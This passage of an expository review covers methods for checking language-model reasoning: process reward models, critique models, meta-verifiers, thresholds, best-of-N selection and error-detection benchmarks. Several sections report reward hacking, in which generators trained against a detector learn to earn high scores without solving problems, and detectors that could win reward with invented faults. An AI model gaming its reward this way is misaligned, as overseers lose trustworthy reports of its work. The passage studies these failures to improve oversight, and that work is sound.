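
To decide which trained version to keep, developers commonly have each detector pick the best of several solutions to each problem, then count how many of the chosen solutions have the right answer. This test can be misleading for a process reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which used eight solutions per problem, the detector trained on their continuation labels scored 65.9% and the one trained on human labels scored 64.9%, although the second was far better at finding errors. A majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%.

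The test gives a detector full credit for choosing a solution with the right answer, even if the steps are flawed. Detectors selected this way can end up scoring the answer rather than the reasoning. Four published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

### Inserting errors on purpose

Training a model to write critiques is difficult when nobody knows which errors the critiques should mention. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI avoided this problem by having people insert errors into programs. The resulting detector, CriticGPT, reads a question and an answer containing code, quotes suspicious passages and explains what is wrong with them.

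Contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were asked to make sure that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions.

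McAleese and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, which started from a GPT-4 model, to write critiques with high predicted ratings. They estimate that a base model without this special training would need about 30 times as much initial training to match CriticGPT's ability to catch inserted bugs.

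Critiques are much easier to rate when the contractor knows the bug and can check whether the critique found it. Contractors agreed less on critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained on those ratings performed worse. But inserted bugs differ from the errors that models make on their own. In the study, inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than the natural bugs, which people had already caught once. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about natural bugs that everyone had missed.

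### Checking whether the reported faults are real

Proofs pose a similar problem because they often have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a language model write solutions. Mathematicians graded a sample of these solutions, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamental flaw.

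The detector reads a problem, a proof and the grading rules, lists the faults it finds, and grades the proof. During reinforcement learning, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade. For example, if it gave 1 to a proof they had graded 0.5, it received a reward of 0.5. It received no reward if its critique didn't follow a fixed format.

The detector can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right grade but supporting it with invented faults. Shao and colleagues therefore asked mathematicians to rate the detector's critiques and trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. They then multiplied the detector's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct grade with entirely invented faults earned nothing.

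Training with the meta-verifier raised the average rating of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, while the detector's grades remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied these ratings, so the increase may partly reflect critiques that satisfy it without being more accurate.

The two kinds of judgement also allowed new proofs to be labelled automatically. The detector analyses a proof several times, and each analysis that reports faults is reviewed repeatedly to check whether they are real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade are confirmed, the proof receives that grade. If no faults are confirmed, the proof receives a 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or are dropped.

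This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if every analysis misses a fault in a proof, that proof enters the training data labelled as perfect. DeepSeek also used the detector's grades as the reward for training its proof generator, which started as a copy of the detector, so the two are far from independent.

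### Reading the generator's activations

Unlike the detectors above, which check the generator's text, an activation reader uses the generator's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The theory is that faulty reasoning leaves traces in these numbers even when the text looks fine.

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, the method in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), turns this activity into a graph for each reasoning step. The researchers first build a replacement for the generator that contains transcoders, components that imitate parts of the original network using features that are easier to interpret. An algorithm then works backwards from the model's scores for possible next tokens, keeping only the most influential connections.

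The points in the graph are input tokens, active features and output scores, and each arrow between them has a weight that shows how strongly one influences the other. For step 2 of the seating solution, such a graph might show whether anything related to the order of the two neighbours contributed to the result 24. The detector has to tell the graphs of correct steps from those of faulty ones.

This requires access to the generator's weights, which rules out models available only through a company's website or programming interface. The graph describes the replacement model, which may not behave exactly like the original. The detector still needs labelled steps to learn from, so noisy labels remain a problem.

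### Setting the threshold

Suppose a process reward model gives the three seating steps scores of 0.97, 0.74 and 0.88. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the solution, but one with a threshold of 0.8 rejects it at step 2. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five thresholds for the 7-billion-parameter detector released by Zhang and colleagues. It used 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers and took the first step scoring below the threshold as the detector's prediction of the first error.

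| Threshold | Correct step flagged | Flagged too early | Flagged too late | Nothing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 11.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.6 | 63.7% | 14.9% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.7 | 63.1% | 20.1% | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 58.5% | 34.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

The detector tends to score steps too high, so a threshold of 0.5 misses many errors. Liu and colleagues chose 0.8, although 0.6 located the first error slightly more often. They wanted to reward a generator for the correct opening steps of failed solutions. For that purpose, only flagging an error too late does harm, because the generator is then rewarded for a wrong step. If the detector flags nothing, the generator gets no reward.

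For someone checking answers, the worst result is a missed error. The last column gives the rate of these, the false acceptance rate. It falls from 12.9% at a threshold of 0.5 to 4.5% at 0.8, while the share of solutions in which the detector flags a correct step before the real error rises from 11.2% to 25.0%. Raising the threshold would probably also make the detector flag more steps in correct solutions, but the test included no solutions with correct answers, so it can't be used to measure the false rejection rate. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, the same detector rejected between 3.6% and 17.0% of error-free solutions, depending on the difficulty of the problems.

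Long correct solutions are more likely to be rejected, because one step scoring below the threshold is enough to reject the whole solution. If each correct step has a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, and these chances are independent, the detector will reject about a third of correct 20-step solutions. The alternative is to apply the threshold to a single score for the whole solution. The best way to calculate that score depends on the labels used to train the detector. Zhang and colleagues recommend the lowest step score or the product of all the step scores for detectors trained on human or language-model labels. With continuation labels, the last step's score works better, because it already estimates the chance that the whole solution succeeds.

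Models that write critiques have settings that act like a threshold. CriticGPT's developers could adjust how strongly the system favoured critiques that quote more passages. A stronger preference finds more real bugs but also produces more invented ones. In its most intensive proof search, DeepSeekMath-V2 stops early only when a proof passes all 64 analyses, which is much stricter than requiring a majority.

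The best acceptance threshold for a detector depends on how often the generator is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate from 20% to 10% but raises the false rejection rate from 10% to 20%, and a person reviews every rejected answer. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, the change catches three more errors and causes seven more unnecessary reviews, so it is worthwhile if missing an error is worse than doing about 2.3 unnecessary reviews. If 95 of the 100 are correct, the change causes 19 more unnecessary reviews for each additional error caught.

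## Why a separately trained detector is not an independent verifier

Training a detector separately gives it different weights from the generator's but does not make the two conditionally independent, because both can still accept the same wrong answer. If the model that labelled the training data also counts 4! seatings in which the two people at the round table are neighbours, it labels that step correct, and the detector learns to accept it.

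### Errors inherited from the labels

Suppose a developer asks a language model to label 100 wrong solutions. Thirty of them contain an error that the labelling model also makes, so it marks those as correct and the other 70 as incorrect. A detector that matches these labels scores 100% on them but still accepts 30% of the wrong solutions.

If we add 100 correct solutions, all labelled correctly, the detector matches its labels on all 200 solutions but matches ground truth on only 170, or 85%. A larger detector or more data from the same labeller would not fix this, because the detector already matches every label.

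A second opinion from the labelling model wouldn't help either, because it passes the same 30.

Real detectors never match their labels perfectly, and that can be an advantage. A detector may reject some of the 30 because it has seen similar steps with the right label elsewhere. Xie and colleagues relied on this when they replaced labels with their detector's scores. But the developer can't tell these useful disagreements from ordinary mistakes without ground truth.

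People can find inherited errors by marking a random sample of the solutions labelled correct, without seeing the labels. In the example, 30 of these 130 solutions are wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain about 11 or 12 wrong ones. Reviewing only the cases where the detector and the labels disagree would find none of them, because the two never disagree in this example.

### Other sources of dependence

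| Source of dependence | A test for it |
|---|---|
| The detector and the generator share a base model or pretraining data | Train another detector on the same labels from an unrelated base, and compare which of the generator's errors each one passes |
| A model wrote or filtered the training labels | Have people mark a random sample, including solutions labelled correct and examples the filter removed |
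| The training errors are unlike the generator's real ones | Compare the false acceptance rate on inserted errors with the rate on the generator's own errors |
| The test labels come from the same source as the training labels | Mark the test again using people, source documents or a program, and see how the result changes |

Every detector built from a base model inherits what that model learned in pretraining, including its errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this with reward models, which score the quality of an output. One reward model chose one of several outputs as the best, and others then scored that choice. Those from the same pretraining run as the first overestimated the quality of the chosen output, even though each had been trained separately after pretraining. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed much less. Combining several reward models reduced the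 problem but did not remove it.

Using an unrelated base model for the detector doesn't fully solve the problem, because two developers may have trained on the same mistaken web pages. Comparing two detectors can't reveal an error that both base models learned, so this test also needs some confirmed, labeled errors from the generator.

When the errors in a detector's training data differ from the generator's real ones, the detector passes the generator's typical mistakes because it was not trained on them. This can happen even if the two models share no beliefs.

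### Training on a model's own judgement

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) deliberately use one language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as both the source of the training signal and the base of the detector. They train the detector without human step labels or correct answers.

The method considers every place where the first error in a solution could be, as well as the possibility that there is none. To score one of these options, the researchers put the label "correct" after each step before the supposed error and "incorrect" after the faulty step. They then multiply the probabilities that the language model gives to these labels. Suppose it gives "correct" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 after the three steps of the faulty seating solution:

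| Supposed first error | Score |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.16 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38 |

The error is in step 2, but "none" has the highest score by a small margin. Reinforcement learning rewards the detector for choosing high-scoring options, so it would learn to answer "none" for this solution.

During training, the language model scores several solutions together, using the proposed labels of earlier solutions as examples for later ones. This makes its judgements more reliable, but the joint score rewards consistency even when the labels are wrong. It could become very high when every solution had the same label, regardless of where the errors were, so the researchers had to add a correction.

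The detector did outperform the model it came from. Its average F1 over the four parts of ProcessBench was about 48, compared with about 37 when the same model judged each solution separately. So distilling a model's judgement into a detector can bring out knowledge that doesn't show up in a single judgement. But the training would not correct an error that the model judges plausible in every context.

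A second test had the detector pick one of eight solutions to each problem. Its picks were right 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% for a detector built on the same base model but trained on human step labels. A perfect picker would have reached 69.1%. This result is weak evidence about whether the source of the labels matters, because all ten detectors in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and Zhang and colleagues had already found this kind of test a poor guide to error detection.

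### One teacher in several roles

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes a detector for questions that require facts from several documents, such as which of two films had the older director. The generator writes one step at a time. The detector, a further-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3, compares each step with ten passages. If the passages don't support the step, the detector returns a diagnosis and advice for correcting the step.

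A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the teacher and influenced the training labels, the choice of test questions and the marking. It extracted facts from the passages and looked for a chain of facts leading to the answer in the answer key. The researchers removed the questions for which it found no chain (3% to 14%, depending on the dataset). The teacher then inserted errors into valid chains and wrote a diagnosis and advice for each one. The researchers used the same filter to select the test questions, and the teacher also judged whether the final answers were correct.

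Average accuracy across five generators was 76.7% without a checker, 85.6% with the detector, and 75.2% when the generators checked their own steps.

The teacher's marking does not explain this gain. When Llama-3.3-70B marked the same answers instead, accuracy still rose, from about 73% to 85%. The share of answers that exactly matched the key, which can be checked without a model, rose from 48.9% to 61.5%.

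The choice of test questions is harder to rule out, because every version of the test left out the questions that the teacher could not trace. Some of these were answerable. One was whether the director of *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* was older than a Finnish director, and the passages gave both birth dates. A detector trained by this teacher might do worse on such questions.

The training labels mattered. When Kwon and colleagues added 5,300 examples that the filter had rejected to the training data, average accuracy fell by 2.6 points, to 83.0%, with a drop for every generator. One rejected question asks for the nationality of the director of the film *3000 Nights*. The passage describes her as Palestinian, but the answer key lists "Lebanon". A detector trained on a chain of reasoning that ends in "Lebanon" learns to approve a step that the passage contradicts. The test questions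 had passed the same filter, so part of the fall may be because the unfiltered training data resembled the test less.

The researchers also replaced the teacher with the weaker gpt-oss-20b and tested three generators on 300 questions:

| Generator | No checker | Detector taught by gpt-oss-20b | Detector taught by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.7% | 86.7% | 89.0% |
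| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 78.7% | 83.0% |

The weaker teacher still produced about two thirds of the average gain, so the method does not need a very strong one. But the experiment varies only the teacher's strength. Both teachers belong to the same OpenAI family and may make many of the same mistakes. A test of whether a detector's errors depend on its teacher would use a teacher of similar strength from another developer and compare which wrong steps the two detectors accept.

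Training on inserted errors alone was not enough, so Kwon and colleagues studied where their first detector failed in use and had the teacher label 848 additional hard cases. Adding these cases raised average accuracy from 82.7% to 85.6%, with a gain of 6.1 points when Llama 3.1 8B was the generator but only 0.4 with Qwen2.5 14B. The training errors became more like real ones, but the labels still came from the same teacher.

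The detector may also have helped the Qwen generators less because it is a Qwen model itself. It added 4.9 to 6.3 points for the three Qwen generators, 8.4 for Gemma and 18.8 for Llama. Llama had the most errors to correct, so the fairest comparison is between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 4B, which started at almost the same accuracy. Gemma gained 2.1 points more, but it is also three times the size and may follow advice better.

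All these figures are for final answers, so they combine the detector's ability to find errors with the usefulness of its advice. With Llama as generator, accuracy was 77.9% with diagnoses alone and 85.4% with advice alone. Anyone relying on the detector's acceptances would need to separately measure the share of wrong steps it passes.

### Selecting and training on the score

Besides grading finished answers, developers often use a detector to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions from the generator, or to train the generator to earn high scores. Either use makes a high score less informative than it was in testing, because selection and training both favor solutions the detector overrates as well as good ones.

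Suppose a detector gives correct solutions an average score of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and wrong ones an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Among five solutions of each kind, the best correct one scores about 72 on average and the best wrong one about 67. Among 100 of each kind, the best correct one scores about 85 and the best wrong one about 88. The detector still scores correct solutions higher on average, but the solution it scores highest is now more likely to be wrong.

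Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the general condition. For bell-shaped scores, accuracy first rises and then falls as candidates are added if correct solutions have the higher average, μ_c > μ_w, and wrong ones the larger standard deviation, σ_w > σ_c. A rough estimate of the number of candidates at which wrong solutions catch up is

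n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

This gives a rough estimate of about 7 in the example, correct only to an order of magnitude, since the average top scores cross at about 27 solutions of each kind. If the two standard deviations are equal and correct solutions have the higher average score, adding more candidates keeps helping.

Choosing by any noisy measurement has a similar effect, known as the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. For example, the change might lower accuracy by 2 points when the error has a standard deviation of 2 points. It will look like an improvement 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about 1 point in those cases. Measuring the chosen change again on fresh questions removes this bias. Running the same detector again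 on the same solution usually doesn't, because it will overrate the solution for the same reason.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of selection on real answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and four reward models ranked them. When one of them, Tulu, received the answers without the questions, accuracy was highest with 4 candidates and 6.0 points lower with 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). When it also received the questions, there was no statistically clear decline.

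The clearest failure came from an unusual set-up, and it did not occur on the easier GSM8K problems even without the questions. Gui and colleagues also examined public collections with up to 32 answers per question, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. Declines were rare, and all of them were in code generation. A detector's average test accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will fail when used for selection. With 64 candidates, there is a nearly even chance that the selected answer comes from the top 1% of the detector's scores, and answers in that range hardly affect the average. It is better to check whether the highest-scoring answers are correct more often than the rest, and to use fewer candidates if they aren't. Gui and colleagues choose the limit on candidates using one half of the labelled data and test it on the other.

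Even checking errors unrelated to a solution's content make selection much less accurate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions and randomly reversed some of a perfect checker's verdicts. Accuracy after selection fell from 77.2% with no reversals to 53.1% when 10% of verdicts were reversed and 28.7% when 30% were. If only 2 of the 32 answers to a question are right, a checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed accepts about 2 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Conditional independence would not prevent this loss of accuracy when a single checker selects the answers.

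Detectors can also do harm earlier, by discarding unfinished solutions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), a generator proposed several next steps and a detector chose which ones to continue. The detectors started as copies of the generators. On GSM8K, process reward models raised the share of problems solved by more than 20 percentage points when the search produced one solution. With 32 solutions, guided search scored about 5 points lower than the generator writing 32 solutions unaided, and almost 30 points lower on harder problems. The comparison favours the unaided generator, because a problem counted as solved if any of the 32 solutions was right, and nobody had to identify which one.

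Searches usually failed because the detector selected the wrong partial solutions. With detectors that estimate the chance of eventual success, 77–89% of failed searches had reached a point where the generator offered at least one workable partial solution, but the detector discarded every workable one. At 32 solutions, search with this kind of detector was 23.9 points behind on the hardest problems, and 32.8 points behind when the researchers left such problems out of training.

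Training a generator on the detector's score repeats the selection many times, and each round moves the generator towards whatever the detector overrates. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen generators using either their unsupervised detector or the one trained on human labels from the same base model. With the human-labelled detector, training collapsed within 50 rounds for one mathematical model and after several hundred for a smaller one, as the generators learned to earn high scores without solving the problems. Also rewarding correct answers on 10% of the data did not reliably prevent this.

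With the unsupervised detector, both mathematical models completed training. The smaller one then averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training on correct answers alone. The third generator, a general-purpose model, learned to exploit both detectors. Gadetsky and colleagues don't fully know why their detector was harder to exploit. The result shows that human labels don't make a detector safe to optimise against, even though they remove one source of dependence. After any such training, the false acceptance rate has to be measured again on the new generator's answers, because the old rate no longer applies.

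### What a dependent detector can still find

The detector that learned from its labels to accept 30 wrong solutions still rejects the other 70, so its acceptances are useful. But its perfect score on those labels doesn't mean that every answer it accepts is correct.

A second model can even find errors that the first makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked a model each factual question once at its most predictable setting and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

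The researchers tested several kinds of detector on both types of error. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Basis for the error score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
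| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A probe is a small neural network that reads a model's hidden states, which are part of its activations. For the last row, Tan and colleagues gave the question and Llama's answer to a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, and trained a second probe on the hidden states that resulted. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

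combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose the weight λ on separate validation data. Across four generators and two sets of questions, adding the second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.082. The smallest gain came when Qwen2.5 14B checked Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family. When they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10.

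The second model helps because self-consistent errors often differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Kim and colleagues found much more overlap on multiple-choice questions, but the answers here were free text, and an error counted as shared only if the second model repeated it every time.

The choice of second model followed the pattern for untrained checkers, where ability mattered at least as much as family. For Qwen2.5 7B, the first model's probe alone scored 0.825 on the science questions:

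| Second model | Both probes | Second model's probe alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 | 0.874 |

Even the small related model helped somewhat. The large models did nearly as well alone as in combination, so this kind of detector can work without the generator's weights, as long as the second model's weights are available.

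These results show that a second model can add information. Repeating the question to the first model was worse than guessing on its stable errors, while a second model's hidden states separated many of them from correct answers. SAFE also supports this, since a detector built from Qwen3 8B raised that model's own accuracy from 80.6% to 86.3%. A sceptic could still object to models verifying models, because the second model can misread the same source or share the same false belief, and its approval then makes a guess look like a finding.

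The sceptic's objection is much stronger when a model's approval is treated as proof. Even with an AUROC of 0.87, the detector rates a correct answer as more suspicious than a self-consistent error in 13% of pairs. Tan and colleagues also tested short factual answers from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to long arguments or stronger generators. The evidence that these detectors work also depends on information from outside the models. The probes were trained on reference answers, and SAFE used the datasets' answer keys. The unsupervised detector was trained without labels, but showing that it could find errors required human labels.

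## Reliability by task and by kind of error

Tan and colleagues' probes worked well on short factual questions, but a checker that works well in one subject can fail in another. It can also catch one kind of error and miss another in the same solution. Researchers measure these differences with benchmarks, which are collections of solutions in which people or programs have marked the errors. Checkers' scores are comparable only on the same benchmark, because benchmarks differ in how difficult their solutions are and in the rules their annotators follow.

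### Steps in mathematical solutions

ProcessBench (2024) is a standard test of whether a checker can identify the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Its problems range from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. Twelve language models wrote the solutions, and experts marked the first wrong step in each or labelled it free of errors.

The score, F1, combines two shares. If *f* is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the right step, and *s* is the share of sound solutions that it passes, then

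F1 = 2*fs* / (*f* + *s*)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A checker that passes everything has *s* = 100% but *f* = 0, so its F1 is 0. One that passes 94% of sound solutions and locates the error in 20% of flawed ones has an ordinary average of 57% but an F1 of only 33%. (Song's F1 for reviews was a different measure.)

A checker can have a low F1 even if it accepts few wrong answers. If it flags step 1 of the faulty seating solution, it correctly rejects the solution but gets no credit because the error is in step 2.

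Newer models have surpassed the early scores on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues' first detector scored 40.1, and their released 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reached 78.3 in 2025. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ProcessBench and on their own benchmark. The best on ProcessBench was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model given only an instruction to find the first error. It scored 84.4 when it could reason at length before answering and 83.4 when it couldn't. GPT-5.5 gained more from the extra reasoning, rising from 72.7 to 80.1.

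None of the 13 trained detectors in that comparison scored above 78.3, so the best general models have overtaken them on this test. Small detectors are still competitive for their size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 73.5, about the same as GPT-5.5 without long reasoning.

Newer detectors don't necessarily score higher. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter detector that allows for errors the generator later corrects. For each step, it estimates the chances that the step breaks a sound solution and that it repairs a broken one. Suppose a solution has a 0.9 chance of being sound before a step, and the step has a break probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.1. Its chance of being sound afterwards is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

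This detector scored 65.8 on ProcessBench when trained on final-answer labels and a fifth of the human step labels in PRM800K. When Gan and colleagues left out the step labels, its score fell to 56.2, but its accuracy at picking the best of several answers only fell from 74.4% to 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues had also found that high accuracy at picking answers can hide a weakness at locating errors.

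### Olympiad problems

Only about a tenth of the problems in ProcessBench are open-ended. The rest have a single final answer, so a checker that saw the answer in training, or can work it out, may spot a wrong solution without following its steps. *Hard2Verify* makes this shortcut harder by using 80 recent math olympiad problems. More than three quarters of its solutions are to open-ended questions, most of which ask for a proof.

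GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps. Mathematical experts who had the official solutions labelled every step, and reviewers checked the labels three times. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, relies on a result without justifying it, or builds on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

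The benchmark has three tasks: judging each step, judging the whole solution, and identifying the first wrong step. Each score is again a harmonic mean, this time of a checker's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on wrong ones.

| Checker | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
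| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

The weak checkers failed mainly by accepting wrong steps. Judging from the published scores, GPT-4.1 passed about 98% of the correct steps and about 86% of the wrong ones, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed about 90% and 78%.

These scores date from October 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote many of the solutions, so part of each model's score comes from checking its own solutions. The annotators could consult an official solution, which is not available for a research proof.

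### From mathematics to science and logic

Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben to test whether checkers can also locate errors outside mathematics. It contains 3,595 solutions by 15 models to problems in nine fields, and about half the solutions have an error. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees looked for the first wrong step in each solution. For the four sciences, their degrees were in the subject. When annotators disagreed, they saw one another's objections. Sun and colleagues kept a label if at least two annotators agreed on it, and in about a fifth of the cases one annotator still dissented.

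The metric is the same F1 as in ProcessBench. These are the scores without long reasoning:

| Field | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 33.6 | 47.3 | 61.6 |
| Physics | 48.7 | 52.7 | 67.6 |
| Chemistry | 40.8 | 43.7 | 55.3 |
| Computer science | 46.2 | 57.0 | 69.4 |
| Abductive reasoning (finding the cause of an observation) | 8.5 | 54.4 | 71.3 |
| Analogical reasoning (finding the most similar story) | 49.4 | 38.6 | 55.2 |
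| Deductive reasoning (what follows from given premises) | 36.7 | 35.2 | 48.3 |
| Inductive reasoning (inferring a rule from examples) | 35.8 | 61.1 | 76.0 |
| Mixed logical reasoning | 36.7 | 60.6 | 69.0 |
| Average | 37.4 | 50.1 | 63.8 |

With long reasoning, GPT-5.5's average rose to 58.9 and Gemini's to 64.4, the best in the study. But Gemini's score on analogies fell from 55.2 to 52.5.

The detector Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was trained only on mathematical solutions. It scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but averaged 37.4 on LSR-Ben. The solutions in LSR-Ben are almost twice as long and may be harder for any checker, which could explain part of the gap. But DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, scored about the same as the detector on ProcessBench (79.8) and 18 points higher on LSR-Ben (55.4), so much of what the detector learned seems to be specific to mathematics.

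Training on other subjects appears to help. VersaPRM, a detector trained on several subjects, and FoVer-Qwen2.5-7B both scored 51.5 on ProcessBench, but VersaPRM averaged 34.1 on LSR-Ben and FoVer only 23.5. Part of this lead may come from the set-up, since Sun and colleagues chose VersaPRM's threshold, but not FoVer's, separately for each field using 40 labelled solutions. Broader training data also did not make VersaPRM reliable in every field, as it scored only 11.3 on deductive reasoning.

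Transfer in the opposite direction, from logic to mathematics, is also weak. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge steps in computer-generated logic problems and then tested it on ProcessBench. Its F1 rose from 4.1 without this training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000, which is still far too low for a useful mathematics checker.

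The trained detectors tend to miss errors, while the general models tend to raise false alarms. On LSR-Ben's flawed science solutions, the detector Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed the first wrong step 56.7% of the time and flagged an earlier, correct step 16.6% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 18.1% and 41.7%. GPT-5.5 also rejected between 25% and 44% of the sound solutions, depending on the field.

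### Clinical reasoning

*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest accuracies for a checker, but they need careful interpretation. The test has 80 items, 20 for each of four kinds of reasoning. Each item pairs a short clinical text with a statement, and the model has to decide whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.

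One kind is causal attribution. For example, the text lists mild side effects in 4 of 12 patients, and the statement says the drug was effective and well tolerated. The text supports the claim that the drug was well tolerated, but not that it was effective, since it has no comparison group or measure of improvement. Another is composition, which depends on combining several facts. In one item, an elderly leukaemia patient receives 120 mg/m² of the drug fludarabine every day for 14 days, and the statement predicts remission and longer survival. The standard course is 25 mg/m² a day for five days, so the treatment would be dangerously toxic.

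The same model identifies the kind of reasoning, solves the item using rules for that kind, and then, in a separate call, checks the solution against the facts and the rules. Jullien and colleagues count the check as accurate if it flags a wrong answer or passes a correct one.

The paper's text puts the checkers' accuracy on causal attribution at 98–100%, but its table lists 98.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 81.6% for DeepSeek R1, 63.4% for GPT-4o and 60.0% for GPT-4o-mini. On composition, accuracy ranged from 15.6% to 49.1%. When the researchers told the models which kind of reasoning each item required, accuracy was 75.0–95.0% on causal attribution and 25.0–90.0% on composition.

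Each of these 32 accuracies, across four models, four kinds of reasoning and both set-ups, equals the accuracy of the solver's first answers. A checker that accepted every answer, and so caught no errors, would produce this result. The checkers evidently did flag some answers, because a later stage revised them, so the table may repeat the solver's results by mistake. In either case, the table isn't evidence that the checkers can find clinical errors. The revisions did not raise the final accuracy in any of the 32 cases.

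Even if the table were sound, the task would make a checker look better than it would on real patient records. The researchers generated the items from templates, so all items of one kind share a structure, and the checker's instructions describe the rule for it. For causal attribution, one visible feature, such as a missing comparison group, is often enough to determine the answer. Real records mix several kinds of reasoning and don't come with the relevant rule. They may also include images, and Jin and colleagues found that checkers accepted most wrong answers when images were involved.

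### Code

The computer-science part of LSR-Ben consists of exam questions, so it doesn't measure how well a checker finds bugs in programs. The trial by Hamdi and colleagues is more relevant, because its bugs were natural. Its tester approved six wrong programs out of 85.

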